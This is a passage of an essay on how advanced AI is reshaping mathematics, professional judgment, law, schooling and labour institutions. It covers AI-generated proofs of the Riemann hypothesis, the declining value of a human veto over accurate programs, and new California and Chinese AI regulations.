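On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools matched Alpöge's statement to the library's own version, and separate programs checked the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims a more general one. He admitted that he was no expert in the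 parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

The other claims were less settled. OpenAI's September proof came with a Lean version, which gave mathematicians confidence that it was right, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) still described it as needing to hold up to further scrutiny. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared.

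OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that about a third of the results had formal proofs. The blogger Neal McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he admits in *After the heroes* (2026) that he understood none of them. The results without formal proofs still need a human referee or a formal version. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings.

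Machines are also checking mathematics that people wrote. Anthropic's agents took 11 days in the summer to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a multi-year project to do the same, concluded that people will soon check new research this way as they write it. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood, and said it had found 96 correctable errors in 47 published papers. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes how Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician in Guadalajara, asked ChatGPT about a calculation he had long wondered about in a paper he co-wrote in 2023. ChatGPT found a mistake in the proof of one theorem. He checked it and agreed, and he seems glad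 to have found out.

### Grief and enthusiasm

Mathematicians drew comparisons with both chess and Go. One likened the Navier–Stokes result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, as Howlett reported in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The British mathematician Kit Yates suggested in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) that the Riemann proof, which came later, might be his field's Move 37.

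Alpöge himself wrote that it was natural to see the proof as an end, "in my case a loss of a principal guiding light", but that he was so amazed by what he had watched happen that he believed it was the dawn of something far greater. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects his remark along with more critical ones. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?", which the proof does not answer at all.

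Others were both excited and uneasy. James Maynard of Oxford, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had produced the proof. His colleague Jonathan Keating had not expected to live to see even the weaker result that OpenAI announced in October. In Hindustan Times's *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". In an interview a month earlier, Tao said there was something romantic about the heroic age, when someone like Andrew Wiles could work alone on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, and that mathematics was becoming industrial.

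Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are the most hopeful, in an essay that McBurnett describes. They compare credit for theorems to gold in a city whose visitors can make gold from anything. Once gold is plentiful, it stops working as money and there is no point in fighting over it. They expect mathematicians to earn recognition by explaining, teaching and judging instead, and they tell young people that there is no race with AI to win. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, but he writes that he held these views before then. The Association for Human Mathematics took the opposite position in October, urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

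Hardly any of these people said they felt stupid. Turing expected intellectuals to feel the most humbled, but these mathematicians mostly complained about not understanding the proof, about how the companies behaved, or about the future of the profession. They may have kept any humiliation to themselves. Journalists also tend to interview people with secure jobs and famous prizes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field that gathers public reflections by well-known mathematicians, warns that its sample does not estimate what the community thinks. A doctoral student whose thesis problem was among OpenAI's 372 groups might have answered differently.

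| | Did people leave? | Human skill | Income and standing | Reasons for doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No, far more people play online | Rose | Top prizes stagnated, but players gained online audiences | Mostly the same, though some top players want less memorising |
| Go | Lee Sedol did, and most professionals stayed | Rose after 2016 | Titles still matter, while masters lost authority | Some players miss Go as an art |
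| Programming | Experienced people stayed, and fewer young ones got in | Learners who rely on AI understand less | Designers of software held up better than coders | Some mourn the craft, others enjoy building more |
| Mathematics | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Posts so far unchanged, credit in dispute | Moving from proving first to understanding |

### Whether understanding is safe

If people value mathematics for understanding, a certified proof that nobody follows has not yet given them what they wanted. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). They define a proof as something people can share that gives them insight, so the Lean code is not a proof, and mathematics is not under threat. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng made a similar point with a helicopter that flies to the top of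 Everest, which would be a fine piece of engineering but not mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

A definition can't protect anyone, however, if machines also learn to provide the insight. McBurnett lists what happened in the ten days after Alpöge's announcement. Colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation that three AI systems had written under his direction. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that marks which steps are still taken on trust. The theorem is not yet well understood, but people who count on machines being unable to explain their proofs are relying on a limit that may not last, as the Vatican departments did when they listed what AI "cannot currently"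 do.

Tao offers a better reason to think that explaining mathematics will need people. He observes that AI tools write mathematics smoothly but give too much space to trivial steps and too little to interesting ones. In a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. When he was young, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, covering them in frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. He concedes that the tools will get better at exposition. Even then, his rule that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert talk on it would still apply, because it is a requirement for people.

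The logician Ali Enayat, in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026), recalls that mathematicians had a small version of this quarrel in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The computer checked more cases than anyone could read through, and critics objected that the proof showed the theorem was true without explaining why. Enayat also discusses a thought experiment, published by the philosopher Yehuda Rav in 1999, about a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any mathematical question. Rav thought such a machine would be a disaster, because mathematicians get their methods and ideas from proofs, and people who could look up the answers would stop developing new methods and ideas.

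Rav's machine only answered yes or no, while Claude leaves behind 17 million lines of working, so the disaster he imagined is not quite the present one. But it suggests that understanding lies between the contest and the result. You have to do it yourself, as in a contest, because a machine can't understand a theorem for you, but as with a result, nobody minds where a good explanation came from. People who love understanding mathematics could therefore have a better time than ever as readers, while fewer people were needed as authors.

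On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo announced a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on for nearly twelve years without AI. By McBurnett's account, about ninety people and their coding agents put the argument into Lean and found that it depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. The case is a small test of whether mathematicians value work for being human, as chess fans do when they treasure human games full of mistakes. Mathematicians were interested in Masullo and took great trouble over his work, but a flawed proof gets no credit for having been written by a human.

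Mathematicians can't keep machines out of the race to be first, the way tournament organisers keep them out of competitions, because a theorem is worth having whoever finds it. The Clay Institute can still decide whom to pay. Its rules, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, require publication in a suitable journal and at least two years of scrutiny, and allow only people to receive the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era" and has not decided what to do about Alpöge.

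Mathematicians also lack the audience that pays for chess. Nestor Guillen of New York University says that people won't give up solving problems any more than they will stop dancing. He is probably right, but most dancers don't make a living from dancing. Hannah Fry asks how anyone will justify funding a university department if AI can advance knowledge faster and more cheaply. One justification is that departments teach, and that engineers and physicists need people who understand the mathematics they use. Tao wants to restrict AI tools quite tightly in training, because correct homework is not the aim. Students would then be like Go players, who study with a program but compete without it. Mathematics students, who have no tournaments to prepare for, would need some other reason to accept the restrictions.

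## What institutions would have to change, and how fast they can

Hospitals, employers, schools and parliaments, like the Clay Institute, have rules that date from before capable machines, and their rules affect many more people. Schools gave marks for essays because pupils had to think to write them, and hospitals gave doctors the last word because nobody else there knew better. Few people wrote these reasons down, so the rules can stay in force after the reasons no longer apply.

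### Why a human veto weakens

Institutions that adopt a capable machine usually promise that a person will keep the final say. That promise is worth most while the person is the better judge. Suppose a hospital has a program that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and is right 95 per cent of the time, while its doctor is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong about scans the program misreads than about any others.

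With only two possible answers, the program and the doctor disagree whenever one is right and the other wrong. The program is right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 per cent, of cases. The doctor is right and the program wrong in 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 per cent. So they disagree in 23 per cent of cases, and she is right in 4/23, or about 17 per cent, of those. If she insisted on her own answer every time, the hospital's accuracy would fall from 95 per cent to 80. If engineers improved the program to 99 per cent, she would be right in fewer than 4 per cent of their disagreements.

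A doctor who kept a record of the results would soon notice this, and so would the manager who appraises her. She would start to defer, as Rosenberg did to his satellite navigation, but with better reason. She would still have her veto but would hardly ever use it.

Experiments support this. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

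Doctors may also lose the skill that makes their second opinion worth having. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detection program and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

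The calculation leaves out several things, some of which favour the doctor. In 1,000 scans, she and the program disagree about 230, and those include 40 of the program's 50 mistakes. When they agree, they are right about 99 per cent of the time. A hospital that ordered a further test whenever they disagreed could catch most of the program's errors, so the doctor is useful for flagging doubtful scans even though she is a poor final judge. She has to give her opinion before she sees the program's answer, or she may copy it.

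The doctor would be less useful if she and the program made the same errors. If both learned from the same misleading records, she might misread all 50 scans that the program misreads, plus 150 others. They would then disagree only on those 150, where the program was right, so comparing their readings would reveal none of its mistakes.

Some errors are also worse than others. Imagine that an employer investigates 1,000 workers for theft, half of them guilty, using a program and a manager who are as accurate as the hospital's program and doctor. If the employer relies on the program alone, it fires 25 innocent people and keeps 25 thieves. If it fires only the workers whom both the program and the manager identify as guilty, it fires 5 innocent people but keeps 120 thieves. Anyone who thinks it much worse to fire an innocent worker than to keep a thief has a good reason to consult the manager,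 even though the manager is less accurate.

Relying on the figure of 95 per cent also assumes that everyone is asking the same question. A program may predict correctly that an operation gives a patient her best chance of living ten years, but she may prefer two good years at home. Somebody also has to answer for the decision. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. English law presumed that a computer was working properly, and the accused couldn't get the evidence to show that it wasn't. Parliament cancelled most of the convictions in 2024. Horizon was ordinary software, and people will find it even harder to challenge an intelligent machine that is usually right.

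### Decisions the law reserves for people

California has adopted something like the rule that a program and a manager must agree. Under its No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that when an employer relies on a system "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't, the employer may not use the result. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on the system and that a person reviewed the result. When the Legislature approved the bill, Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, said it would be the first such law in the nation if enacted, according to the California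 State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that checks timecards and flags a worker as chronically absent. A reviewer opens the worker's file, finds that the worker is on legally protected leave, and must disregard the result. Even if the program counted the absences perfectly, the reviewer helps because she has information the program lacked. It doesn't matter how accurately she reads timecards.

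The act is weak in other ways. National Law Review notes that it doesn't define "primarily", that each violation costs an employer $500, and that a union contract can waive the requirements if it protects workers in other ways. The act also requires the reviewer to corroborate a decision, which is easier than making the decision independently. A busy manager who trusts the program will usually find something in the file that supports its decision.

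Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to face important decisions based solely on automated processing. Companies could argue that this right didn't apply because a human signed the final letter. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about a German credit agency. It ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

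Newsom also signed a law on AI in medicine, which Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes. From January 2027, clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional uses independent judgment whenever AI informs a patient's care. But he vetoed a companion bill that would have protected staff from retaliation for following or overriding the AI. It would also have stopped AI developers from escaping blame by arguing that a clinician should have overruled their system. Newsom thought the bill's standard of proof was impractical and said the labour commissioner lacks the medical knowledge to judge such disputes.

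The law requires the doctor in the example to judge independently, but her record shows that she is usually wrong when she overrules the program. If she defers to it and a patient dies, the company that made the program can say she should have known better. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position, who take the blame for a system they barely control, "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

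China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover programs that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact, but not customer service, work assistants or education. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, or design a service to replace real social contact. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems likely to attempt suicide. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to stop the service.

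Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) gives one reason for official concern, a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. That is a large share, even if some teenagers may have given that answer on a bad day. The rules' exclusions will be hard to apply, because a lonely child can confide in a homework assistant as easily as in a virtual friend.

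Laws that reserve work for people because people do it better will lose their justification as machines improve. California bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. If the only reason for that rule is quality, clients will eventually ask why they are paying for worse briefs. The state's ban on relying on AI to fire workers is more durable, because a worker may reasonably want an accusation to come from someone she can question, however good the software is.

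### Pay, praise and schooling

Most welfare institutions depend on people earning wages. In 2024 the United States government collected more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and most of that came from people's work. About half of Americans get health insurance through an employer. If machines replaced many workers, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed its help.

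Some translators already report losing pay. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, when the programs were much weaker, 36 per cent of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income. The worst affected may have been more likely to answer.

It is hard to design help for people who have lost their jobs to machines without knowing who they are. From January 2027, California will require employers to label a layoff notice "technology displacement" if automation is wholly or substantially the cause, and to list the jobs and tasks affected, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. New York State added a box about automation to its notices in March 2025, and journalists who checked the filings over the following months found that no employer had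 ticked it. Employers may have been reluctant to admit that AI caused layoffs, or it may seldom have been the direct cause. California will require more detail, but employers will still decide whether automation was the cause.

Colleagues have been slow to stop praising effort, even where employers want faster work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. Participants expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and observers did judge AI users that way. So workers hide their use of AI. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57 per cent of employees who use AI said they had presented its output as their own.

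Schools have had to respond more quickly, because students adopted AI before teachers did. A 2025 survey for Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute found that 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessments, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. At the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to take-home psychology exams under invented names. Markers failed to flag 94 per cent of these submissions and, on average, gave the AI-written answers higher marks than those of real students.

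Pupils can now get marks for essays written by AI without learning to write. In a study of nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how using a chatbot affects learning. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers avoided most of the drop in exam scores.

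Some institutions have found workable ways to assess students who have access to AI. Since 2025 the University of Sydney has divided assessments into supervised ones, where teachers control the use of AI, and open ones, where students may use it freely. Exams can exclude AI for a few hours, as chess tournaments do. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several companies switched off their chatbots' ability to answer questions from photographs.

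Deciding what to examine is harder. If schools teach writing because employers pay for it, that reason weakens as machines write better. But people also work out what they think by writing, which is a reason to teach it however well machines write. There is a practical reason too. The judgments of the doctor in the calculation are useful as an alarm only because she learned to read scans herself, so a society that wants people to check its machines has to keep teaching them to do work that machines can do without them.

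### People who think machines are conscious and people who don't

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, told *The Guardian* in November 2024 that he expected "social ruptures" over whether AI is conscious. He predicted that people who believe AI can suffer would see others as cruelly exploiting it, while those others would think the believers deluded. He compared this to the way countries and religions differ about whether animals have feelings.

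Birch explains why the dispute may be hard to settle in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025). Language models learn from human writing, so they can imitate the signs people use to recognise feeling in one another, and many users will mistakenly believe they have found a friend. But an unfamiliar form of consciousness could also arise in a machine, and nobody would know how to recognise it. On this view, a user learns nothing about whether a chatbot feels anything by talking with it for a year.

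The psychologist Lucius Caviola and the philosopher Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median participant gave a 90 per cent chance that a computer could in principle have experiences, a 65 per cent chance that such a computer would exist by 2100 and a 20 per cent chance that it would exist by 2030. Participants expected many of these systems to claim consciousness and rights, and people to disagree widely about them. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think conscious machines are likely, since they are more likely to study the question. The forecast of disagreement is safer than the dates, because it requires only that machines seem conscious to some people.

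AI companies were already taking different approaches in August 2025. Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare matters. Four days later, Suleyman of Microsoft argued in an essay that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would campaign for its rights. That month, OpenAI also replaced a chatbot model that many users had grown fond of. They protested so strongly that the company brought the model back for paying customers within days.

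At Davos, Harari asked whether countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, and Utah did in 2024. Such laws settle who can own property but won't end family disputes. A widow might leave her savings to keep her AI companion running, and her children might ask a court to overturn the will because they think she was deluded. American states allow people to leave money in trust for the care of a pet, which is not a legal person either, so a legislature could permit similar trusts for AI companions without deciding whether they feel anything.

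Politicians also disagree about what to call the machines. Houle expected the word "artificial" to fall out of use. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American diplomats to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the old term, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The orders suggest that opinions about machines may come to depend on party loyalty, as American opinions about evolution do, though neither order was about consciousness.

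### What the public and the experts expect

Most people are wary of AI, but some countries are much warier than others. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, the median country had 34 per cent of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16 per cent more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited. Only 16 per cent of South Koreans were, even though a machine had beaten their Go champion on live television. In an NBC News poll of American voters in March 2026, 57 per cent thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

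Few pollsters ask whether people feel humbled by AI. The closest they come is asking about abilities people may lose. In another Pew survey in 2025, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16 per cent thought it would make them better. Half expected it to weaken people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent expected an improvement.

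A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to win the technology race with China, provides an outside check on the Future of Life Institute's poll about superintelligence. It asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed. Eighty per cent wanted to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. People can support a slowdown in a survey without giving anything up, but legislators who want to act would not be defying the public.

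Anderson and Rainie (2026) of Elon University invited more than 4,000 technologists, academics and officials to say how people will cope with AI for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, and 386 responded between December 2025 and February 2026. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. Ten per cent thought most people would adjust very resiliently, 43 per cent somewhat, 36 per cent a little and 9 per cent not at all.

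These experts were not a random sample, and they were forecasting other people's resilience. Participants in the study of alien life also expected humanity to cope worse than they would themselves, so the experts may be too pessimistic. The researchers also asked how many people would keep a sense of self and purpose, which is closer to the psychological question, but did not report the answers.

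The experts' essays are more useful than the survey's percentages. Many of the experts told Anderson and Rainie that most people will accept AI's influence passively and so won't feel any need to be resilient. Someone who lets an assistant choose her news, her doctor and her pension may never notice a crisis, a worry Kulveit and colleagues share. The experts therefore wanted institutions to act first, instead of relying on individuals to have enough "grit". They suggested independent safety audits, a legal right to contest a machine's decision, taxes that discourage replacing workers, and areas of work where employers ban AI.

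Nigel Cameron predicted that governments would keep employment figures high by repeatedly lowering the retirement age, and would tax machines to replace the lost revenue. Earlier retirement might also help people who are out of work, since unemployed Germans felt better when they reached retirement. But people would then depend on the government for their income, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Closing Thoughts*, the data ethicist Michael Zimmer expects AI to spread "in fits and spurts" because costs, cautious institutions and public resistance will hold it back. The Estonian computer scientist Jaak Tepandi sees little hope that the ways people cope will change significantly in the next few decades. If Zimmer is right, people will have longer to adjust, so Tepandi's pessimism matters less.

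### Whether institutions can change in time

The best-measured precedent is what Robert Allen called Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Allen found that output per worker rose nearly four times as much as real wages between 1780 and 1840. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90 per cent and real wages 123 per cent. By 1900, output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level, and real wages were about 2.5 times theirs. Wages had made up most of the lost ground after 120 years, but a weaver born in 1780 would have been 60 before they began to catch up.

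In Allen's explanation, new machinery made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit roughly doubled. Factory owners invested much of the profit in more machinery, and eventually there was enough machinery for wages to rise along with output. Legislation came slowly and plays little part in his account. Parliament appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833, provided for elementary schools throughout England and Wales in 1870 and gave trade unions secure legal status in 1871. Other economic historians, notably Gregory Clark, think wages rose earlier than Allen's figures show, so the length of the pause in wage growth is disputed.

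People are adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached about 20 per cent three years after they went on mass sale. But occasional use does not transform an economy, and Americans still used AI for only about 5 per cent of their working hours in early 2026.

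A pause in wage growth caused by AI might be shorter than Britain's, because companies can build data centres faster than Victorians built mills and railways. It might also never end. British wages caught up because people still had to operate the new machines, so more machines meant more demand for workers. If AI can also do the new jobs, investing in more of it won't raise wages. The share of output that American businesses outside farming pay to workers fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Most of that fall came before AI could have caused it, so AI would be adding to a trend that governments have already failed to reverse.

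Legislators move faster now than in 1833. McNerney introduced his first bill against robot bosses in December 2024. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling its restrictions "overly broad", according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. He later signed a version that drops hiring and promotion and takes effect in July 2027, about two and a half years after McNerney introduced the first bill. Chinese regulators published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025 and were enforcing them within seven months, without having to persuade an elected legislature.

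An emergency can make democracies act faster too. In March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of people whom the pandemic kept from working. The scheme opened for claims a month later and eventually supported 11.7 million jobs. But everyone could see the pandemic, and ministers expected it to pass. Job losses are harder to see when they happen gradually, as employers leave vacancies unfilled, and it is much harder for a government to promise millions of people a permanent income than temporary support.

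Changes that depend on training people can't happen so quickly. England began reviewing its school curriculum in 2024 and plans to start teaching the new one in 2028. A child who starts school that year will leave in the 2040s. If AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, schools and tax systems have a fair chance of keeping up. If it takes over most intellectual work within a few years, governments will probably be able to ban some abuses and pay emergency benefits, while a generation finishes an education designed for jobs that no longer exist. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two by slowing AI development, but California needed longer than that to make one narrow rule about firing people.
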